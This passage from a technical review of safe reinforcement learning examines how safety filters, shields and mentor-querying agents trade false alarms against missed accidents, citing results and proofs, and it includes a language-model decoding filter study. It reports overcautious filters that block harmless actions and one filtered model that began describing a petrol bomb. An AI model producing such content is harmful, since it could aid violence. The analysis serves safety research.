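The theorem gives two guarantees, both of which hold with a chosen probability. The expected cost of every episode stays within the budget, and after enough episodes, the policy that ActSafe selects earns within *ε* of the best policy in the *reachable set*. This set contains every policy an agent could certify as safe in *H* rounds of expansion if it knew each cost to within *ε*. The theorem requires at least one safe policy to start from and does not cover safe policies outside the reachable set.

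A round of expansion can be very small. For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step and noise of 0.1, and changing a command by some amount changes the cost and the next state by at most that amount. Then *D* is about 100,100 times the average change in the commands. If a policy leaves 5 units of the budget unused, one round can change its commands by only 0.00005 on average, so changing them by 0.5 takes at least 10,000 such rounds. The required number of episodes also grows at least in proportion to *H* + 1 and to the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. The theorem therefore shows that false alarms within the reachable set eventually clear, but it doesn't guarantee that they clear in a useful time.

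The practical version drops the distance *D* and accepts any policy whose cost stays within the budget under the worst learned model. As and colleagues tested it with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the average model and an explorer with no safety constraint both incurred some. Those two earned more reward afterwards, and As and colleagues attribute the practical version's lower reward to its pessimism.

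For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble and first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. On three navigation tasks with rewards too sparse to guide the agent to the goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that sought reward from the start, and it exceeded the cost limit only once.

### Safe regions that the agent cannot reach

A certified safe set that expands from its edge cannot cross an unsafe gap. Suppose an unsafe setting *z* lies between a certified setting *x* and a safe setting *x*′. Because the slope is at most *L*, the score at *x* is below *h* + *L* · *d*(*x*, *z*). To certify *x*′ from *x*, that score would have to be at least *h* + *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′), which is higher because *x*′ is further away. If unsafe settings completely surround the starting region, this test cannot certify anything beyond them, however much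 data is collected.

The gap can block exploration even if every setting in it is safe. If the agent can learn scores only to within 0.1, it cannot use a setting that is 0.05 above the threshold to certify its neighbours as safe. A strip of such settings therefore stops the agent just as an unsafe strip would. For this reason, Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from its starting point rather than the best safe setting overall. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) relies on the Gaussian process alone, without a slope limit, but its goal is also the best setting within the safe region reachable from the start.

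The requirements are stricter for a robot that moves between states. Shinde and colleagues add a state to the safe set only if the state is safe and the robot can travel safely both to it and back to the previous safe set. A harmless patch of ground behind a ditch fails this test even if the robot's sensors show that it is harmless.

A robot can reach separate regions by starting trials that it cannot certify as safe and stopping them in time if they become dangerous. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt to do this. It first explores the starting region, then learns which physical states its proven controllers can recover from. Next, it tries settings that the ordinary test rejects and monitors the robot throughout. If the robot comes close to the edge of the recoverable states, a proven controller takes over.

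A stopped trial does not prove that the new setting would have failed. The algorithm clears false alarms directly by rechecking its stopped trials whenever the set of recoverable states grows. If a trial would no longer trigger a stop at the same point, the algorithm may repeat it.

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm, where the controller has to keep the pole upright. The first stage took 20 trials and found the best setting SafeOpt could reach. The second stage took 100 trials. Most trials in the third stage were stopped, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better setting. The pole never fell. A standard method that discourages risky trials but doesn't rule them out found a similar setting in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

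A false alarm can persist when the best controller has to swing the arm beyond the states from which a known controller can recover, because the algorithm stops it every time. In the pendulum tests, each stopped trial also entered the Gaussian process as a reading exactly at the safety limit. If the stop was a false alarm, that reading makes the setting and similar ones look less safe than they are.

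### A shield that adapts to new data

Brorholt and colleagues studied the problem using tables of counts, where data from one action doesn't improve the estimates for similar actions. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, a program re-estimates the probabilities from all the data and computes a new shield. By default, the shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action passes, the shield allows every action whose worst-case risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

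They compared three estimators. The first, MAP, gives a single estimate for each probability and starts as if each possible outcome had already occurred nine times. The second, LUI, gives an interval that narrows with the data but has no formal guarantee. The third, PAC, gives an interval with a formal guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one safe and one a failure, and never fails. With their settings, the MAP estimate of its failure risk falls to 5% after 162 trials. LUI takes 190 trials if its interval initially runs from almost 0 to 1, and PAC takes more than 2,200 if it spreads the permitted error over 4,000 transitions.

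Brorholt and colleagues tested both pessimistic and optimistic shields with the two interval estimators. An optimistic shield allows almost every action until experience shows that it is dangerous, so its mistakes are usually missed alarms, which are corrected when an accident happens. A pessimistic shield usually errs by raising false alarms, which can persist.

Brorholt and colleagues ran tests on five simulated tasks with between 202 and 2,000 states, repeating each configuration 100 times. In most tasks, the default shield, which is pessimistic and uses LUI, led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe.

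False alarms reduce the agent's reward. In the gravity-well task, the final policy earned 19.86 with the true-model shield and 8.27, or 58% less, with the learned one, at nearly the same risk of 4% to 5%. Both shields used the same limit and lookahead, so the gap comes from not knowing the model, though part of it may be time lost while the policy readjusted after each new shield.

The learned shields also narrowed exploration. In one task, an ant must get around a predator to reach a goal. A map of one run of 10,000 episodes shows that agents with pessimistic LUI and PAC shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths. With the true-model shield, the agent moved much more freely around its route, while with MAP it hardly left the area around the start. The learned model's average accuracy improved most at the first update and changed little after that, because most new data came from transitions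 the agent already used.

A task about avoiding a collision between two aircraft shows how such an error persists. The agent finds an imperfect route early and flies it often, so the intervals along that route narrow and it looks fairly safe. Other routes keep their wide intervals and look dangerous, so the shield keeps the agent on the first route even if a safer one exists. The final policy's risk was 8.3%, above the 5% limit, because often no action passed the normal test.

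To escape this trap, the agent chooses 5% of its actions at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. It then missed better routes in the ant and gravity tasks, though the restriction made no significant difference in some other tasks. Random choices clear false alarms because they let the agent take blocked actions, but this also adds risk. In an episode of 100 steps, about five are random, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training.

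Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either, as the final rewards and risks show.

| Episodes between updates | Ant: reward | Ant: risk | Sinkholes: reward | Sinkholes: risk | Gravity: reward | Gravity: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 | 9.7% | 78.71 | 5.4% | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 500 | −10.46 | 11.0% | 84.78 | 4.1% | 2.95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 | 4.5% | 57.05 | 3.6% | 8.27 | 3.9% |
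| 1,500 | 6.17 | 3.7% | 54.40 | 3.6% | 11.02 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 | 4.0% | 57.93 | 3.6% | 12.92 | 8.2% |

In the ant task, early updates made the final policy less rewarding and more dangerous. A likely reason is that all actions look about equally bad before the first update, so the shield allows nearly all of them. A longer first phase gives the agent broader data before the shield starts to restrict it. But in the sinkholes task, where the agent looks for goals among holes, the two shortest intervals between updates produced the highest rewards.

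### A filter that loosens as its model improves

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for continuous states and neural networks. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble on an initial dataset and treats the model as reliable only in the *certain set*, where the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. Like UNISafe, it counts a step outside this set as a failure, even if the step would be harmless.

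The filter learns only in the model, where mistakes do no damage. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that stays both safe and certain, and a large penalty otherwise. A second network, the task policy, then learns the task while the filter corrects its actions, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. The real data improve the model, so the certain set grows and the next filter can permit more actions. Dyna-SAuR penalises the task policy for each correction, so false alarms can teach it to avoid safe actions. However, both networks are trained from scratch in every round, so this avoidance doesn't carry over.

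With this reward alone, a filter has no reason to permit more than it must. Dyna-SAuR therefore adds a penalty for restrictiveness. In each state, the filter produces a vector *u*, which defines a boundary through the space of possible actions. Actions on one side pass, and the filter moves those on the other side to the nearest permitted action. For a single command between −1 and 1, the length of *u* is exactly the share of commands that the filter rejects, so a length of 0.1 rejects a tenth of them. Training maximises

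*Q*(*s*, *u*) − *c* · ‖*u*‖,

where *Q* is the expected total of the filter's rewards and *c* sets the price of restrictiveness.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In CartPole, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a goal at the edge of the permitted area, far from the initial data. The certain set had to grow a long way before the agent could reach the goal, and the agent got there with at most one failure per seed. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to walk without violating its constraints. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. Its reward was the highest of the safe methods on CartPole and matched the best of them on Walker. A method without any safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

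These counts leave out the initial data collection, for which a real robot would still need a safe source. Eisele and colleagues also did not count false alarms, but one of their CartPole tests gives indirect evidence of them. When they removed the penalty for restrictiveness, the filter still prevented failures well but the agent performed worse, so the filter must have been blocking actions it could have allowed. In another test, they stopped giving the filter extra training from states shortly before a failure and from high-reward runs, and failures increased while performance fell slightly.

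On Walker, performance levelled off and the certain set grew less than on CartPole. Eisele and colleagues conclude that Dyna-SAuR does not yet expand the certain set efficiently in high-dimensional spaces. Walker has 17 state dimensions, compared with four for CartPole. Making a region 10% wider in every dimension increases its volume by 46% in four dimensions but by about 400% in 17, so the agent needs far more data to push the edge outwards by the same distance. Dyna-SAuR also doesn't direct the agent towards uncertain places as ActSafe does, so the certain set grows mainly where the agent goes in pursuit of reward. Eisele and colleagues suggest adding active exploration of the model.

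## Can false alarms be reduced without more accidents?

Many false alarms come from loose calculations or from ignoring available information, and an agent can eliminate these without exceeding its limit on missed alarms. But no method eliminates all false alarms when data are scarce, because a harmless action and a slightly dangerous one usually produce the same results at first.

### A limit that applies to every method

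Suppose an agent has tried an action *n* times without a failure. Either the action never fails, or it fails with probability *q*, which is just above the permitted risk. In the second case, the designer wants the agent to allow the action with probability at most *δ*.

Let *a* be the probability that the agent allows the action after *n* trials without a failure. In the second world, the chance of such a run is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the agent allows the dangerous action with a probability of at least *a* · (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Keeping to the designer's limit therefore requires

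*a* ≤ *δ* / (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In the first world, no trial ever fails, so the agent always sees this result and allows the harmless action with probability *a*. It raises a false alarm with a probability of at least

1 − *δ* / (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For *q* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, the limit is 95% with no trials, about 86% after 100 and about 63% after 200. It falls to zero at 299 trials.

The argument doesn't depend on how the agent decides, so it holds for a table of counts, a Gaussian process or a neural network. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson test clears the action at 299 trials, and no method that relies on these trials alone can be sure of clearing it sooner. Most of the much longer wait under Hoeffding's inequality was therefore unnecessary.

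The trials themselves can cause accidents. In the second world, 299 trials include at least one failure 95% of the time. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a related limit for an agent that chooses in each round whether to act or abstain. Acting earns at most 1 point but may lose any amount, while abstaining earns nothing. The further a situation is from familiar ones, the larger the possible loss.

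Suppose the agent faces 1,000 rounds, all so unfamiliar that acting might lose it 999 points. Acting is either good in every round or bad in every round, with equal probability. Compared with the best choice, the agent loses at least 499.5 points on average if it ever acts and 500 if it never does. Abstaining teaches it nothing, so it can't find out whether acting is good without risking the 999-point loss.

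When some situations are familiar, Liaw and Plaut let the agent act within a trusted region until the data show that acting does harm. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. The region's radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is 13.8 for a million rounds. If the chance that a situation lies further away than *R* is 1/*R*, the agent abstains in about 7% of rounds because the situation is too unfamiliar, and it never learns how many of those alarms were false.

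### What each remedy changes

The remedies differ in whether they remove waste, add information or accept more risk.

| Remedy | False alarms | Missed alarms | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter bounds | Fewer | At most the permitted rate | Whatever the tighter proof requires |
| Caution aimed at uncertain actions | Fewer | Fewer or more | Uncertainty is high wherever predictions are wrong |
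| Earlier data | Fewer | Fewer | The data come from the same environment |
| A simulator | Fewer | Fewer | The designer knows how wrong the simulator can be |
| A trusted policy | Fewer | No more | The policy is as safe as the designer believes |
| Advice | Fewer | Fewer | The adviser is safe, and the agent knows when to ask |
| A looser threshold | Fewer | More | The extra risk is acceptable |

Tighter bounds, such as the newer ones for Gaussian processes, allow errors more often, but still within the permitted rate. For example, a designer might accept a 5% chance of allowing an action that has a 1% risk of failure. A rule that requires 1,000 trials without a failure would allow such an action only 0.004% of the time, which is far stricter than necessary. Requiring 299 trials instead raises this to just under 5%.

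Concentrating caution on uncertain actions, as the uncertain safety critic does, can reduce both errors because it makes better use of the same data. An encoder that keeps safety-relevant details can also reduce both errors. The two-world limit still applies, but few learned filters are close to it.

Information from other sources changes the limit. An agent that starts with records of 200 trials without a failure needs only 99 of its own. But if those records come from dry roads and the agent now drives on wet ones, they may make a dangerous action look safe.

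A simulator can reduce the number of real trials even further. Suppose an action never fails in millions of simulated runs, and the designer knows that simulated and real failure rates differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. The real risk is then at most about 0.5%, so the action meets a 1% limit without any real trials. If the rates can differ by two percentage points, simulated runs alone cannot show that the action meets the limit, no matter how many there are.

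A trusted policy gives the agent a known safe way to continue after a first step, so more first steps pass the check, as in SOOPER.

Moving the threshold adds no information. An agent that always allows an action after 100 trials without a failure stops raising false alarms about the harmless action, but it also allows the action with a 1% risk 37% of the time. It allows an action with a 5% risk only 0.6% of the time, so most of the extra mistakes involve actions close to the limit. Optimistic shields are much more permissive than this agent.

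### Asking a mentor

Advice lets an agent learn about an action without trying it. An unnecessary question takes the mentor's time, but the agent loses little reward because the mentor chooses a good action for it. The answer can also prevent later alarms in similar situations.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and weights each by how well it fits the data. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

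Pessimism alone would discourage exploration, so the agent can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly picks one world model and one model of the mentor, according to its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks the mentor when that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random amount, or when its own worst-case reward is zero.

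Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − *b*) / *w*.

Here *b* is the share of belief that the agent's models must cover, and *w* is the initial weight of a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among the models it considers. The agent therefore expects no reward after causing the event, and either does something else or asks the mentor.

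The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. But this kind of safety depends on false alarms, because the theorem covers harmless new events as well as catastrophes, and the agent avoids each one until the mentor has caused it once.

The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a million, keeping the probability to 5% requires models that cover 99.999995% of the agent's belief. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise *w* considerably. Cohen and Hutter don't give a rate at which questions become rarer. The agent's calculations are also feasible only for very simple sets of models.

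### How often does the agent need help?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give rates for an agent that learns from a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes how dangerous its own actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for the agent to be nearly as likely as the mentor to get through all the rounds without a catastrophe, while asking for help in a shrinking share of them.

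In general, false alarms can't be reduced without more accidents. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.0025%. An agent that asks a mentor 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 0.001%, while the mentor's is 100%.

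Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and an answer must carry over to similar situations, so that the risk of reusing it grows at most in proportion to the distance between the situations. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. It queries the mentor whenever no earlier answer recommended the predicted action in a close enough situation. It also queries the mentor occasionally at random to improve its predictions.

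In *n* dimensions and *T* rounds, the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the exponent to (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) and extends the result to agents that must earn reward in an environment where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The table shows the share of a million rounds in which the agent would ask, leaving out constants and logarithms.

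| Dimensions | Rate from 2024 | Rate from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 46% | 25% |
| 17 | 82% | 68% |

The 2025 rate falls to 1% after 100 million rounds with one dimension and after 10²⁰ rounds with four. The agent needs so many questions because it has to cover the whole space with answers, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would help a lot. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. An imperfect detector can make the agent ask needlessly if it is too sensitive, or let the agent act when it should have asked if it misses an unfamiliar situation.

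All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is unsafe. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learning from bad advice. An expert who mostly picked wrong actions at random could be no help, and one who deliberately misled the agent could leave it worse off than with no advice.

A mentor who acts has one advantage over a person who watches the agent and blocks its actions, as people did in the Atari experiments. Cohen and Hutter point out that a watcher may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves.

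### Controlling the false-alarm rate directly

Most methods set a limit on missed alarms but not on false alarms. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse for language models, which write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its filter uses the probability *V* that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual. The filter blocks any token that would take *V* below a threshold *c* and draws another.

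An intervention counts as false if the model's own response would have turned out safe. Statisticians call this a Type I error. To bound it, let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely, and define

*S* = (1 − *V*)/*V* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

*S* measures how much more common the text so far is among unsafe responses than among safe ones. It starts at 1, because *V* equals *p* before the first token. Among responses that end safely, *S* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game: it may rise or fall, but its expected next value always equals its present one. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches *k* times its starting value to 1/*k*. *V* falls below *c* exactly when *S* exceeds (1 − *c*)/*c* · *p*/(1 − *p*), so

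probability of a false alarm ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the model answers safely 90% of the time and the threshold is 30%, the filter interrupts at most 4.8% of safe responses. Raising the threshold to 50% increases this bound to 11%. If the model answers a riskier prompt safely only 50% of the time, a threshold of 30% gives a bound of 43%. The bound covers the whole response, so it needs no correction for the number of tokens.

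With the true *V*, the filter also never makes the model less safe on average for any prompt. But *V* is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small neural network. The estimate may not behave like a fair game, so the bound may fail and the filter may not improve safety.

Conformal calibration on safe responses restores the limit on false alarms, no matter how poor the estimate is. The engineer ranks the safe responses by the lowest estimated value each reached and sets the threshold from that ranking. But the limit now applies only to the average rate over all prompts, so some kinds of prompt can have far more false alarms. And with a poor estimate, the threshold has to be so low that the filter misses many unsafe responses. For a reinforcement learning agent, the engineer would also have to recalibrate the threshold as the agent's policy changed, because its earlier safe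 runs would no longer be representative.

The results show how much a filter improves safety at a given false-alarm rate. Without a filter, 84% of responses to one set of prompts were harmless.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
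| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

A limit of 5% did not measurably improve safety. Cutting harmful responses from 16% to 6.5% required a limit of 45%. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with the researchers on 91% of a sample, so small differences in the table mean little.

At the 5% limit, the filter changed about 17% of all responses. Safe responses can make up only about four of those 17 percentage points, so most of the changed responses would have been harmful without the filter. Since the share of harmless responses did not rise, many of the changed responses apparently stayed harmful. The filter can also turn a false alarm into an accident. In one example, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but the filtered response began to describe one.

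Even so, the filter left many responses unchanged, while the three other methods changed every response. It also combined safety with helpfulness at least as well as those methods on two of the three sets of prompts.

### Guarantees or tuned thresholds?

Researchers disagree about whether a safety check needs a proof or only a threshold that works well in tests. One argument for proofs is that an engineer tuning a threshold learns that it is too loose only after an accident, which is too late if the first accident destroys the robot. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss.

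Tests also give weak evidence that a strict limit on risk is met. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.01% takes almost 30,000 trials without a failure. A method can also do well on average but badly in some cases, as SafeOpt did with *β* = 2.

Defenders of tuned thresholds can reply that a proof only moves the uncertainty into its assumptions. An engineer may be unable to check the limit on a function's complexity, the measure of similarity or the mentor's judgement, and the guarantee no longer holds if any of them is wrong. The settings a proof requires can also make an agent useless, as SOOPER's theoretical *λ* almost certainly would.

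*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tests a cautious agent that has no safety guarantee. The agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly or 0.25 points for asking for help. It isn't told that asking for help is the cautious action. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on digits alone and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic of 20 networks. When it was then given new pictures one at a time, it asked for help with 89% of pictures of clothing and 68% of letters, but only 2% of digits.

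Those are low rates of needless questions, but the agent still answered with a digit for 11% of the clothing pictures. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of them. The method gives an engineer no way to predict that drop before the test.

Critics of proofs are right that an uncheckable assumption is no safer than an untested threshold. But a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so researchers can look for ones that are easier to check. Fiedler and colleagues did this with LoSBO by replacing the norm assumption with limits on slope and noise.

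Tuning the threshold makes most sense where accidents can be counted without harm, as in a simulator or with text that nobody has read yet. For a robot that must not crash even once, the engineer has to tune the threshold somewhere else and assume that the results carry over. That assumption can be as hard to check as the ones in the proofs.
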